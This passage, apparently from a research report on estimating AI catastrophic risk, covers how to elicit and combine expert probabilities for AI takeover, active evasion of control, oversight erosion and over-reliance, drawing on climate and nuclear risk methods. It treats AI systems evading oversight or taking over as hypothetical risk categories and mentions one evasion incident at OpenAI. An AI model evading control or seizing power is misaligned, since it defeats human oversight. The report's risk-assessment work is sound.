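The experiments show that the two kinds of estimate disagree, but not which one is wrong. In the United States, more than nine deaths in ten have natural causes, so the estimate of 73% from the separate causes was too low, but closer than the 58% from the single question. Splitting would probably have made the estimates worse for accidents, homicides and suicides, because giving natural causes 58% leaves 42% for the rest, which is already several times too high.

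There are no such statistics to compare the AI estimates with. A single figure will be too low if experts forget some routes to disaster, and a sum of separate figures will be too high if each route seems likelier while they are thinking about it. Grace and colleagues found that researchers who had thought a lot about the social impacts of very capable AI gave a median of 9% across the extinction questions, while those who had thought little about them gave 5%. Careful thought may reveal dangers that other people overlook, but worried people are also more likely to spend time thinking about the subject, so the comparison is weak evidence for either explanation.

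Estimates given as a single figure can be very unstable too. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. People who had first seen the odds of some rare events gave the much lower answers. According to AI Impacts, one example was the 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. It's unclear whether the examples made those answers more accurate or just lowered them.

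The simplest check is to ask the same experts for the likelihood of the whole risk and of each part. If the parts are exclusive and complete, each expert's figures for them should add up to their figure for the whole. If the parts overlap, the figure for the whole should lie between the Fréchet bounds. Survey software could detect an impossible combination immediately, show the expert the answers side by side and prompt them to change one. Grace and colleagues instead discarded impossible answers after the survey closed, such as those from about 200 respondents who had said that AI was less likely to have reached a milestone by a later date than by an earlier one.

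Showing experts their inconsistencies makes their answers consistent, but not necessarily accurate. An expert who sees 10% for the whole and 30% for the sum of exclusive parts can raise the first, lower the second or move both toward the middle. The reason for the choice is useful to know. "I had forgotten about infrastructure" is a good reason to raise the total, while "I gave everything at least 5%" is a good reason to lower the parts. Varying which question comes first is also useful, because people may try to make their second answer match the first.

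Researchers can also give different lists to randomly chosen groups. In the invented example above, a group that sees one category for loss of control gives 22%, and a group that sees four gives 31%. The equal share rises by 30 percentage points between the two lists, from 50% to 80%, while the answers rise by nine. The weight on the equal share is therefore 9/30, or 30%. Removing the equal share's effect from the first answer gives the original belief, (22% − 0.3 × 50%) / 0.7 = 10%. This calculation works only if the simple model is right and the weight is the same for both lists. Even without the model, readers could take a large gap between the groups as a sign that the list had shaped the answers.

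Small expert panels make it hard to detect whether splitting a risk changes the total people give. Individual answers to the three extinction questions in the AI survey had standard deviations of 22 to 26 percentage points. With that much variation, researchers would need about 1,100 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a difference of three points. If they split a panel of 125 experts in two, they could reliably detect only differences of about 12 points or more. For most panels it would be better to give each expert both lists, some weeks apart, so that differences between people don't hide the effect of the list.

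## Can experts estimate how likely the outcomes are to occur together?

People can estimate fairly well how closely two things go together if they know both and have seen them vary many times, as with height and weight or the levels of neighbouring rivers. Nobody has shown that experts can do this for takeover, active evasion, oversight erosion and over-reliance. A complete set of estimates would also require more questions than most experts would be willing to answer, but the answers to a few well-chosen questions can supply much of the missing information.

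### Fifteen numbers

Four events that each either happen or don't can combine in 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 ways, from none of them to all four. The probabilities of these combinations must add up to 100%, so specifying them all takes 15 numbers, or 2^n − 1 for n events. The four marginal probabilities provide four of those numbers, and a joint probability for each of the six pairs provides six more. The other five concern three or four events at once.

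Nesting reduces how many numbers experts must estimate. If every takeover involves evasion, the four combinations with takeover but no evasion are impossible, which leaves 12 combinations and 11 numbers. But the count grows very quickly with the number of events, reaching 16,777,215 for the 24 categories in the 2025 Delphi study of AI risks.

*A Framework for Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability* (2013) points out that experts usually supply far too few numbers to determine the rest, so every method of combining their answers makes assumptions, at least implicitly, about the missing numbers. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) write that most current models of AI risk assume independence and that this is rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably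 also good at helping that malware avoid detection.

Collecting even a partial set of probabilities takes time. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes interviews with medical experts about part of a model of oesophageal disease. The interviewers met the experts for two hours every two weeks and took about two months to get the conditional probabilities, even though they had told the experts that rough figures would do.

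### Ways of asking

*Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) reports two experiments that compared six ways of asking about dependence. The participants were business students with some statistical training. They were asked about pairs for which the researchers had data, such as height and weight, or a company's shares and a market index. The table covers five of the methods, with invented questions about AI. The results come from the original study and from a review of the research, *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* (Werner, Bedford and colleagues, 2017).

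| Method | Example question | Accuracy | Impossible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint probability | How likely is it that evasion and erosion both happen? | Worst of the six | Frequent |
| Conditional probability | If oversight erodes, how likely is evasion? | Fourth of the six | Frequent |
| Correlation | From −1 to 1, how strongly do reliance on AI and neglect of checks go together? | Best of the six | Not a problem |
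| Concordance | Pick two countries at random. If A relies on AI more than B, how likely is it that A also checks it less? | Reasonable | Rare |
| Verbal scale | Which of seven descriptions, from "very strong negative" to "very strong positive", fits best? | Good | Few |

Participants also found direct questions about correlation easier than the alternatives, and questions about joint and conditional probabilities the hardest. Werner and colleagues report that people tend to overestimate the chance that two events both happen and underestimate the chance that at least one does. An expert who did both would overstate the overlap between two dangers.

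In practice, however, analysts mostly use conditional probabilities, because they can put the answers straight into their models. Werner and colleagues found 53 case studies in which experts had estimated dependence, and conditional probabilities were the most common method. The research on correlation is also less settled than it appears in the table. Some researchers consider direct estimates of correlation unreliable, even from trained statisticians. Most of the tests used simple pairs of variables, like height and weight, and many studies used students instead of experts.

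There is a further problem with using correlations for events that either happen or don't. The correlation between two such events is

r = [P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B)] / √[P(A) × (1 − P(A)) × P(B) × (1 − P(B))].

As *Bayesian networks for enterprise risk assessment* explains, the marginal probabilities limit the values that r can take. With evasion at 20% and erosion at 30%, r must lie between −0.33 and 0.76, so an expert who says 0.9 has given an impossible answer. The scale is also misleading. If takeover has a probability of 5% and every takeover involves evasion, r is only 0.46, even though that is the highest value these probabilities allow. Asking experts directly for correlations worked in the experiments, but it may therefore not work for the four notions unless the questions are about quantities, such as how much a country relies on AI.

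Concordance questions have a different limitation, because they need a population to draw from. *Correlations and Copulas for Decision and Risk Analysis* (Clemen and Reilly, 1999) gives the example of an endangered tree frog with a single population. To relate the population's size to the temperature, an expert would have to imagine two separate populations of the same frogs. Clemen and Reilly warn that the method may be less useful for one-time events, such as the extinction of a species. It could work for over-reliance and oversight erosion, since there are thousands of hospitals and government offices to compare, but there is no such population for a takeover of the world.

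The most encouraging recent evidence comes from a study of river flows. Rongen, Morales-Nápoles and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Expert Elicitation of Dependence Between River Tributaries Using Nonparametric Bayesian Networks*, asked seven specialists in hydrology and flood risk how strongly the flows of ten tributaries of the Meuse are correlated. The specialists didn't have to estimate all 45 pairs. They drew arrows between the rivers they considered directly related and gave a figure for each arrow. Software calculated the other correlations and kept the specialists from entering impossible combinations. All seven produced correlations that closely resembled those in the measurements. The task may have been easier, though, because they knew the subject well and rivers in the same region often rise in the same storm.

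### An impossible set of answers

Suppose an expert puts the probability of evasion at 20%, the probability of erosion at 30%, and the probability of evasion if oversight has eroded at 80%. Each estimate sounds reasonable, but together they imply a 0.80 × 0.30 = 24% probability that both occur. That is impossible, because evasion and erosion can't be more likely to occur together than evasion is to occur at all.

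Software can catch this as soon as the expert enters the third number, because with these marginal probabilities the chance of evasion given erosion can't be more than 20/30, or about 67%. An interviewer can also catch it by asking how likely evasion would be if the checks held. The expert's earlier answers imply a probability of (20 − 24)/70, or about −6%, which is impossible. If the expert says 10%, the overall chance of evasion is 0.80 × 30% + 0.10 × 70% = 31%, which shows that 20% was too low or 80% too high.

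The right correction depends on how the mistake came about:

- The expert may have forgotten about erosion when estimating evasion. Evasion should then go up to 31%.
- The expert may have exaggerated the effect of erosion. Lowering the 80% to 43% would give a joint probability of 13% and leave the other two answers alone.
- The expert may have reversed the question, and meant that 80% of evasions would happen where oversight had eroded. The joint probability is then 0.80 × 20% = 16%, and the chance of evasion given erosion is 53%. Werner and colleagues list this "confusion of the inverse" among the known biases.
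- The expert may have been thinking of any attempt at evasion when giving the 80%, and only of attempts that do serious damage when giving the 20%. The numbers may then be fine, but the questions need rewriting.

A program could make the answers consistent by reducing the 80% to 67%, but they would then imply that no AI system ever evades control while human checks are working, which the expert may not believe. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), a paper on forecasts by language models, warns that simple mechanical corrections can improve one forecast at the expense of another. It recommends using the evidence and reasoning behind each forecast to decide what to change. An interviewer can ask human experts for those reasons.

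Consistency checks can be run before the outcomes are known. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) applied them to language models' forecasts of stock returns several years ahead. (A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens, and people whose probabilities are inconsistent can be led to accept one.) But an expert who treats all the dangers as independent will pass every consistency check, as long as no danger is a special case of another.

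### What makes AI harder

Rongen and colleagues could compare their specialists' answers with measurements from 106 periods of high water. For loss of control, there is almost no data to check experts' answers against. Jackson and colleagues note that the catastrophes AI risk models are meant to anticipate haven't happened, and that near misses are poorly documented. Climate scientists have also asked experts how events with little historical record, such as the collapse of different ice sheets, depend on each other, but they can draw on well-tested physics.

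In many expert studies, the organisers include some questions whose answers they already know, and give more weight to the experts who do well on them. Researchers have measured the dependence between failures of AI agents, so an AI study could base such questions on their results. For example, before showing experts the results, it could ask them how often two copies of the same model fail on the same task. But an expert who answers well may still know little about how hospitals become dependent on software. A good record on ordinary forecasts isn't enough either. Werner and colleagues describe a rainfall study in which the experts who were best at estimating single quantities were not the best at estimating dependence.

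The outcomes can also influence each other in both directions. Over-reliance can weaken oversight, but weak oversight can also increase reliance, because officials who no longer read the decisions forget how to make them. A serious evasion can lead to tighter checks, as it did at OpenAI. The question "If oversight erodes, how likely is evasion?" doesn't specify which comes first. An expert who imagines erosion leading to evasion may give a high figure, and one who imagines evasion leading to tighter checks may give a low one. Adding dates solves this problem but requires many more estimates. If each of the four outcomes can happen before 2030 or between 2030 and 2035, experts must estimate 255 numbers for eight events.

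Disagreement about definitions can also look like disagreement about dependence. Suppose two experts expect the same things to happen. Out of 100 possible futures, both expect oversight to erode in 30. They expect AI systems to attempt evasion in 90% of futures, whether or not oversight erodes, and to attempt serious damage in 13 of the 30 futures with erosion and 7 of the 70 without it. One expert counts every attempt as evasion and reports that erosion makes no difference. The other counts only attempts to do serious damage and reports that erosion raises the chance of evasion from 10% to 43%. An organiser who saw only these answers might think the experts disagreed about how AI systems behave.

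### Shorter questionnaires

The simplest way to measure the overlap is to ask experts for the probability that at least one event happens, as well as the probability of each event. For two events, these answers determine the probability that both happen exactly. If evasion is 20%, erosion is 30% and at least one of them is 37%, the probability of both is 20 + 30 − 37 = 13%. For more than two events, the answers give only the total overlap, but that is enough to prevent double counting. Because people tend to underestimate the chance of at least one event, it would be sensible to ask some experts for the probability that none happens and check whether the answers are consistent.

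Asking experts about a few pairs of outcomes also helps, and some pairs are much more informative than others. The table uses the earlier invented example, with evasion at 20%, erosion at 30% and over-reliance at 40%. Takeover is again part of evasion and doesn't affect the result.

| What the expert estimates | Numbers needed | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| The three marginal probabilities | 3 | 40% to 90% |
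| The same, plus evasion with erosion (13%) | 4 | 40% to 77% |
| The same three, plus erosion with over-reliance (24%) | 4 | 46% to 66% |
| The three marginals and all three pairs | 6 | 46% to 51% |
| The three marginals and "at least one" | 4 | 51% |

The best pair of outcomes to ask experts about depends on the decision. One question about erosion and over-reliance narrows the range from 50 percentage points to 20, because these are the two most likely events and they overlap the most. But a question about evasion and erosion is more useful to an official who wants to know whether better oversight would prevent evasion.

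Forecasters have already used a design of this kind for AI risk. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked AI experts for forecasting questions whose answers would be most informative about the long-run danger. The forecasting website Metaculus then published a set of these questions (Metaculus, *Conditional Trees*, 2024). The main question is whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100, and four others are about earlier warning signs. These five events make ten possible pairs, but Metaculus asks forecasters only about the four that link a warning sign to the main question. It doesn't ask how the warning signs affect each other, so readers can't learn from the answers how much to worry if two appear at once.

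A Bayesian network is a more complete approach. It is a diagram with an arrow from each event to the events that it directly influences. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses one for each of its attack scenarios, and explains that each variable needs numbers only for the arrows leading into it. For loss of control, a very simple network might be:

over-reliance → oversight erosion → active evasion → takeover.

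The network needs six numbers, while the full set would need 11. In the invented example, over-reliance has a 40% probability. Erosion has a 60% probability if over-reliance occurs and 10% if it doesn't. Evasion has a 43% probability if erosion occurs and 10% if it doesn't, and takeover has a 25% probability if evasion occurs. The network reproduces all four marginal probabilities and gives the same 51% chance of at least one event as before.

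It does this by assuming that over-reliance affects evasion only through erosion. In the example, that isn't quite true, so the network gives a 10% chance that evasion, erosion and over-reliance all happen, when the correct figure is 13%. Adding an arrow from over-reliance to evasion would fix this but require two more numbers. Standard networks also can't contain loops, so they can't show reliance and erosion reinforcing each other unless the events have dates.

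A Bayesian network requires many estimates when one event has many causes. *Designing a Bayesian Network for Preventive Maintenance from Expert Opinions* (2009) notes that an event with three yes-or-no causes needs eight conditional probabilities, and recommends asking experts about only one condition at a time. In a related shortcut called noisy-OR, experts estimate how likely each cause is to produce the event alone. If over-reliance alone would erode oversight 50% of the time and a commercial race alone would do so 20% of the time, the two together would do so 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 60% of the time. In an experiment that Werner and colleagues describe, a version of this method that allowed for unlisted causes was more accurate than asking for every conditional probability. But noisy-OR assumes that each cause works separately, so it would underestimate the danger if a race eroded oversight mainly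 in places that already relied heavily on AI.

Experts who can't estimate a joint probability may still know something useful about it. Druzdzel (2013), in *Elicitation of Probabilities for Belief Networks*, proposes using whatever they are willing to say to rule out some of the possible values. Suppose an expert puts evasion at 20% and erosion at 30%, and adds that evasion is at least twice as likely when oversight has eroded as when it hasn't. The joint probability must then be at least 9.2%, so the chance of at least one of the two is between 30% and 41%. Without the extra statement, the upper bound would be 50%. An assessment could publish the narrower range with the statement behind it, and readers who disagreed with the statement could use the wider range.

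### Combining the experts' answers

Using more experts generally helps. *Multiple Methods* (Winkler and Clemen, 2004) found that averaging estimates of correlation over several experts, or over several ways of asking, could make them more accurate, though each added expert or method helped less than the one before. But averaging different parts of the experts' answers separately can produce a combination that none of them believes.

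Conditional probabilities are the easiest to get wrong when combining experts' answers. Suppose one expert gives a 10% chance of erosion and a 90% chance of evasion if erosion occurs, so the joint probability is 9%. Another gives 50% and 10%, so the joint probability is 5%. The average of the two joint probabilities is 7%. Averaging the experts' answers to each question first gives 30% for erosion and 50% for evasion given erosion. Multiplying these gives 15%, which is higher than either expert's joint probability.

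Averaging can also create dependence that no individual expert reported. Suppose an optimist gives evasion and erosion a 10% chance each, a pessimist gives each 50%, and both consider them independent. Their joint probabilities are 1% and 25%, which average 13%. But the average probability of each outcome is 30%, and multiplying those averages gives 9%. Some of this extra overlap makes sense for a reader who doesn't know which expert to trust. If oversight did erode, that would be a reason to believe the pessimist, and so to expect evasion too. The overlap doesn't mean that either expert thinks erosion causes evasion.

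The results are harder to interpret when different people answer different questions. Suppose one group puts evasion at 20% and erosion at 30%. A second, more optimistic group would put them at 10% and 15% and considers them independent, but the organisers ask it only for the probability of both, which it puts at 1.5%. Combining the two groups' answers gives a 1.5/30 = 5% chance of evasion given erosion, compared with 20% overall. Erosion would then seem to make evasion less likely, although the second group doesn't believe this and the organisers didn't ask the first group how the two are related. Software that checks probabilities for consistency would not flag these numbers, because they are mathematically possible.

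Randomly assigning people to questions reduces such differences between groups but doesn't remove the effects of wording. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, for example, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was lower for AI advances in general than for people's inability to control AI. Subtracting the second median from the first would give a −5% chance of these outcomes from all other AI-related causes.

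It is safer to have each expert estimate both the marginal probabilities and the overlap, resolve any contradictions with that expert, and only then average the results. If the full questionnaire is too long, the organisers can give different pairs of outcomes to different experts, as long as everyone who estimates a joint probability also estimates the two corresponding marginal probabilities.

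## How do climate assessments report separate risks that interact?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, reports many risks separately even though they overlap and can make each other worse. It describes how serious each risk is at different levels of warming, and avoids double counting mainly by not adding the risks together. Other researchers have estimated combined risks, and two of their studies asked experts how one danger affects another.

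### Likelihood and confidence

IPCC authors use two scales, which Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, set out. Confidence describes how well supported a finding is. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement as low, medium or high, and then choose one of five levels of confidence from "very low" to "very high". These levels are not probabilities. Likelihood is the probability of an outcome, and each term has a fixed range:

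| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The IPCC's sixth assessment, completed in 2023, kept both scales.

The terms are easier to compare than words like "low" and "modest", but still hard to combine. If four outcomes are each "unlikely" (0–33%), the chance that at least one happens could be anything from 0% to 100%, since four times 33% is more than 100%. Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer authors to give a narrower numerical range when they have enough information.

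Authors may state the likelihood of an event only when they can determine its probability and have high or very high confidence in the finding. The probability can come from expert judgement, so a historical record isn't required. Authors must not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know. If they know only the direction of a change or its order of magnitude, they should give a level of confidence where possible. If a process is poorly understood or can't be measured, they should describe the evidence and agreement without assigning a level of confidence.

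Mastrandrea and colleagues also ask authors to assess a cause and its effect separately. Scientists might be very sure that losing an ice sheet would flood coastal cities, but much less sure that it will be lost. Similarly, an AI assessment could report high confidence that evasion is easier where oversight has eroded, without implying that oversight will erode.

Authors have not always used the scales consistently. In the IPCC's fourth assessment, the physical science group mostly used likelihood, while the impacts group used both scales, according to the IPCC's *Annex A* (2010). The 2010 guidance was meant to fix this, but author teams in the fifth assessment still had different ideas about how the scales relate.

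### Five overlapping reasons for concern

Since 2001, the IPCC has summarised the dangers of warming under five "Reasons for Concern":

- damage to unique and threatened systems, such as coral reefs;
- extreme weather;
- the uneven distribution of harm between people and regions;
- total damage worldwide;
- large-scale singular events, such as the loss of an ice sheet.

The five categories overlap a great deal. A marine heatwave that kills a coral reef and ruins a poor fishing community belongs in at least three of them. The overlap doesn't cause double counting, because the IPCC never adds the categories together. It shows each one as a vertical bar beside a temperature scale, in a diagram called the "burning embers". The colour changes from white to yellow, red and purple as the risk goes from undetectable to moderate, high and very high.

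These levels combine how likely harm is with how bad it would be, so they can't be added like probabilities. Readers can compare the temperature at which each category reaches a given level. In the IPCC's 2022 report on impacts, the risk to unique and threatened systems becomes very high at about 1.5 °C of warming above pre-industrial levels (range 1.2 to 2.0 °C), and the risk from extreme weather becomes very high at about 2.0 °C (range 1.8 to 2.5 °C).

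For the 2022 report, authors used a structured procedure to set the levels. They reviewed the research, individually judged where each transition should go, then compared and discussed their answers before agreeing on a range and a level of confidence. Critics had complained that earlier versions didn't adequately explain how authors had placed the colours. Others object that calling a risk "high" is partly a value judgement, and that temperature alone leaves out how fast the warming happens and how well people adapt. The procedure may not remove every bias. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and that they can stick too closely to values from previous reports. The second warning applies here because each new set of embers starts from an old one.

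The 2022 report also identified more than 120 key risks and grouped them into eight "representative key risks": low-lying coasts, ecosystems, critical infrastructure, living standards, health, food, water, and peace and mobility. These risks interact too. For example, a drought can damage harvests and water supplies, and the resulting hunger can make people ill or force them to move. The report describes such links in text and diagrams, but it doesn't estimate the probability that several of the eight risks, such as those to food and water, become severe together.

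### Asking how one tipping point affects another

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a small change, such as slightly more warming, has a disproportionately large effect. In *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system* (2009), Kriegler, Hall and colleagues asked experts about five such effects: the Atlantic Ocean's overturning circulation could largely shut down, the Greenland ice sheet could melt, the West Antarctic ice sheet could disintegrate, at least half of the Amazon rainforest could become another kind of vegetation, and El Niño conditions could become more persistent.

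The researchers first defined each event by its final state. An ice sheet can take many centuries to melt, so they asked experts for the probability of "triggering" the change, which means starting it or making it inevitable. The experts answered for three ranges of warming up to 2200: below 2 °C, 2–4 °C and above 4 °C, relative to 2000.

The experts gave a lower and an upper probability for each event. An expert who answers "10% to 60%" would pay at most 10 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the event happens, and would want at least 60 cents to sell the same bet. Someone with no idea can answer "0% to 100%". Kriegler and colleagues chose this format partly because asking about a disaster can make it seem more likely. With a range, experts could express concern through the upper figure and doubt through the lower one. They set the lower figure at zero in 71% of cases for low warming,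 33% for medium and 10% for high.

Experts then considered whether, if one tipping point had already been triggered, they would think another was more likely, less likely, possibly either, or neither. Five events give 20 such ordered pairs, and in 12 of them most respondents saw some effect. In 7 of those 12, the majority expected the first event to make the second more likely. For example, a more persistent El Niño could dry out the Amazon. The question specifies which event comes first, so the direction of the effect is clear.

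The experts then estimated the factor by which one event would multiply the probability of another. In an invented example where the first event always comes before the second, an expert gives the first a 20% chance and the second a 30% chance. The expert thinks the first would multiply the chance of the second by between 1 and 2. If the first event has happened, the second has a 30% to 60% chance. The chance of both is 6% to 12%, so the chance of at least one is 38% to 44%.

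Finally, Kriegler and colleagues averaged the answers of the experts who knew each subject best and calculated bounds on the probability of triggering at least one of the five changes. They did this once weighting these experts equally, and once letting the weights vary widely to find the lowest result.

| Warming above the 2000 level | Lower bound, equal weights | Lower bound, most cautious weights |
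|---|---|---|
| Below 2 °C | 10% | 0% |
| 2–4 °C | 36% | 16% |
| Above 4 °C | 69% | 56% |

The headline figures of 16% and 56% are lower bounds on the chance of at least one event, even with as much overlap as the experts' answers permit. The upper bounds were almost useless, because all but one were about 100% and the exception was 86%. A third of the experts' individual ranges covered at least half of the scale, so a precise total would have been surprising.

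The study had weaknesses that an AI survey would probably share. Experts chose which tipping points to discuss, so different people estimated different parts of the total. Kriegler and colleagues tested how much this mattered by combining individual experts' answers in many ways, and the cautious bounds contained at least 96% of the results. Participation was voluntary, so worried people may have been more likely to take part, and 9 of the 52 participants declined to give any probabilities. To keep the questionnaire manageable, the researchers also asked for only one multiplier for each pair of tipping points, regardless of the amount of warming.

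### How dependence changes the worst case

The second study concerned an amount rather than a set of events. For *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019), Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues asked 22 experts at two workshops to estimate how much the Greenland, West Antarctic and East Antarctic ice sheets will raise sea level. For each ice sheet, the experts estimated three processes: snow accumulating, meltwater running off, and ice flowing into the ocean. They gave a median, a low value and a high value (the 5th and 95th percentiles) for each process, at several dates and two levels of warming.

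Three processes on three ice sheets make nine quantities and 36 pairs. This was too many to ask about, so the researchers chose 10 of the pairs they considered most important, plus three links between ice sheets, as Bamber and colleagues explain in their supplement. They asked two questions about each pair:

- If one quantity is above its median, how likely is the other to be above its median?
- If one is above its 95th percentile, how likely is the other to be above its 95th percentile?

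For unrelated quantities, the answers would be 50% and 5%. The second question matters because two processes can be only weakly related most of the time and still reach extremes together. A common statistical model, the Gaussian, treats the most extreme values as unrelated however strong the ordinary relationship is. An AI study might need the same distinction, because small lapses in oversight might be unrelated to small acts of evasion, while a complete collapse of oversight could easily coincide with a very serious evasion.

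The experts also answered 16 test questions with known answers about their field. Only eight did well enough for their forecasts to count, and two of these received more than half of the weight. The researchers built a complete set of probabilities for each of the eight, including that expert's views on dependence, before averaging the sets.

The supplement shows what difference this made. For 2300, with 5 °C of warming, it gives the sea-level rise that has a 5% chance of being exceeded:

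| How the three ice sheets are combined | Rise with a 5% chance of being exceeded |
|---|---|
| As if they were independent | 823 cm |
| With the experts' dependence | 966 cm |
| Adding the three separate 95th percentiles | 1,208 cm |

Adding the three high values overestimates the high-end total rise because it assumes that all three ice sheets always reach their extremes together, while assuming independence underestimates it. The average total rise is 287 cm (63 + 113 + 111) in every case, because averages can be added whatever the dependence.

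Dependence between risks can greatly change the chance of a disaster while hardly changing the average outcome. Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke (2024), in *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, reanalysed the answers for 2100 with 5 °C of warming. With dependence included, the average rise stayed at about 59 cm and the median fell from 48 to 44 cm, but the chance that the ice sheets add more than two metres rose from 1% to 4.8%. An engineer who designed a sea wall for a two-metre rise and assumed independence would underestimate the chance of a higher rise by a factor of almost five.

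Bamber and colleagues criticise the IPCC's fifth assessment for limiting its sea-level figures to the "likely" range, which stops at the 83rd percentile. In their own results for 2200 with 5 °C of warming, the 83rd percentile is about 2.5 metres and the 95th is 7.5 metres, so a report limited to the "likely" range would leave out the most dangerous outcomes.

These results call for caution, partly because the experts gave their views on dependence only for 2100 and 5 °C, and the researchers applied them to every other date and to 2 °C as well. Kurowicka and colleagues also found that their models couldn't reproduce some of the answers. For example, one expert put the chance of two of Greenland's processes being extreme together at 70%, but the closest available model gave 47%. More generally, *Characterizing uncertain sea-level rise projections to support investment decisions* warns that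 experts tend to be overconfident, and that their judgement is hard to check against known data when nobody has observed what they are predicting.

### Sixteen tipping points in a computer model

A more recent study, *High probability of triggering climate tipping points under current policies* (Deutloff, Held and Lenton, 2025), calculated the probabilities with a simple climate model instead of asking experts for them. It covered 16 tipping points, using estimates of their threshold temperatures from a 2022 review by David Armstrong McKay and colleagues. The study ran the model 5,000 times for each emissions scenario, each time with different threshold temperatures and a different estimate of how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases. In the simplest version, a tipping point counted as triggered when the temperature passed its threshold.

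In the scenario closest to current policies, with about 2.8 °C of warming by 2100, the probability of being triggered averaged 62% across the 16 tipping points on the most cautious assumptions. This implies that about ten of the 16 would be triggered on average. The probability of triggering at least one is higher and must be at least 96%, because the West Antarctic ice sheet alone has a 96% probability of being triggered.

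The model includes one kind of interaction. If the Amazon dies back, or permafrost thaws abruptly or collapses, the released carbon causes more warming, which can trigger other tipping points. Under current policies, this interaction raised the average probability only from 64% to 67%. The 64% assumes that crossing a threshold triggers the change immediately. Deutloff and colleagues left out other physical links, such as those through ocean currents, and acknowledge that these could still cause a cascade in which one tipping point triggers the next.

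But the model does capture a large source of overlap, because all 16 tipping points respond to the same temperature. A run in which the world gets very hot will trigger many of them. The code and results are public, so anyone could find the probability of at least one tipping point, or of any particular combination, by counting the runs in which it happens. Kriegler and colleagues handled the shared temperature differently. They asked about each range of warming separately, so that the multipliers could mainly reflect the direct effects of one change on another.

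Four tipping points appear in both studies. The older figures in the table are averages that other researchers later derived from the experts' ranges for medium warming.

| Tipping point | Experts in 2005–2006 | Deutloff and colleagues, current policies |
|---|---|---|
| Greenland ice sheet | 52% | 93% |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | 34% | 96% |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 22% | 39% |
| Amazon rainforest | 48% | 44% |

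The comparison is rough because the older study covered the period to 2200 and the newer one the period to 2500. Deutloff and colleagues think the increases come mainly from new evidence, such as observed ice loss, that the thresholds are closer than scientists believed. The table also shows an advantage of separate figures. A single probability of triggering at least one tipping point would have risen between the two studies, but readers could not have told from it that concern had grown mostly about ice and that the Amazon estimate had barely changed.

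Even with a model, the estimate depends heavily on how triggering is defined. In the lowest-emissions scenario, where temperatures peak and then fall, the average probability of triggering is 26% if briefly crossing a threshold is enough, but 11% if the temperature has to stay above it.

### What a shared temperature scale makes possible

All of these methods relate each risk to warming, which scientists can measure and which means the same thing in every category. Readers can look up the risks for coral reefs, extreme weather and ice sheets at whatever temperature they expect, whether 2 °C or 4 °C. Relating risks to warming also separates different kinds of disagreement. Bamber and colleagues gave their experts temperatures instead of emissions to keep disagreement about how ice responds to heat separate from disagreement about how much heat the emissions would cause.

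A shared scale, such as temperature, can also make overlap much easier to estimate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a cool future and a hot future are equally likely. Two dangers each have a 10% chance in the cool future and a 70% chance in the hot one, and they are independent within each future. The chance of at least one is 19% in the cool future and 91% in the hot one, which averages 55%. Each danger has a 40% chance overall, so treating them as fully independent would give 64%. The two estimates differ because both dangers depend on temperature, and accounting for that dependence doesn't require asking experts for a joint probability.

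AI has no agreed counterpart to temperature. Possible substitutes include the computing power used to train a model, its scores on standard tests, and the length of the tasks it can complete. These all relate to capability, so they may be useful for takeover and active evasion. They are less useful for over-reliance, because a hospital can become dependent on ordinary software if it dismisses the staff who could work without it. Oversight erosion depends heavily on budgets, laws and competition between companies. Two countries with access to the same AI models could therefore face very different risks, but a scale based on capability would put them at the same point.

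Climate risks don't depend on temperature alone. People also cut down the Amazon, so Kriegler and colleagues told their experts to assume that no more than 20% of it would be deforested in the long run. They added that assumption for one of five events, but an AI assessment would need many more, including assumptions about how widely people use the systems, who checks them and what the law requires.

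## How does nuclear safety divide accident risk and add it up again?

Nuclear engineers sort reactor accidents by what starts them and by how far they progress. They put each accident in only one category at each stage, so they can add the categories' probabilities without counting an accident twice. Within each category, they also add the probabilities of combinations of failures that do overlap. This is a good approximation when each combination is extremely unlikely, but it overstates the risk when the probabilities are large. Multiplying the safeguards' separate failure probabilities understates the risk when one cause can disable several safeguards at once.

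Engineers call the method probabilistic risk assessment. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) applied it to five American power plants in *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), better known as NUREG-1150. One of them was Surry, a two-reactor plant in Virginia. The NRC analysed the first reactor as it was around March 1988.

### From a power cut to a damaged core

A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, so it still needs cooling water. The analysis starts with an initiating event, such as a burst pipe or a loss of grid power. Engineers then draw an event tree, a diagram that branches into success and failure at each safety system that should respond. Each path ends with either a safe reactor or a damaged core.

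Suppose a reactor loses grid power. Its backup generator has a 1% chance of failing, and if it fails, a reserve pump has a 5% chance of failing too (these numbers are invented). The generator works in 99% of cases, the generator fails but the pump works in 0.95%, and both fail and the core is damaged in 0.05%. No accident can follow two of these paths, because the generator and the pump each either work or fail, so the three figures add up to exactly 100%.

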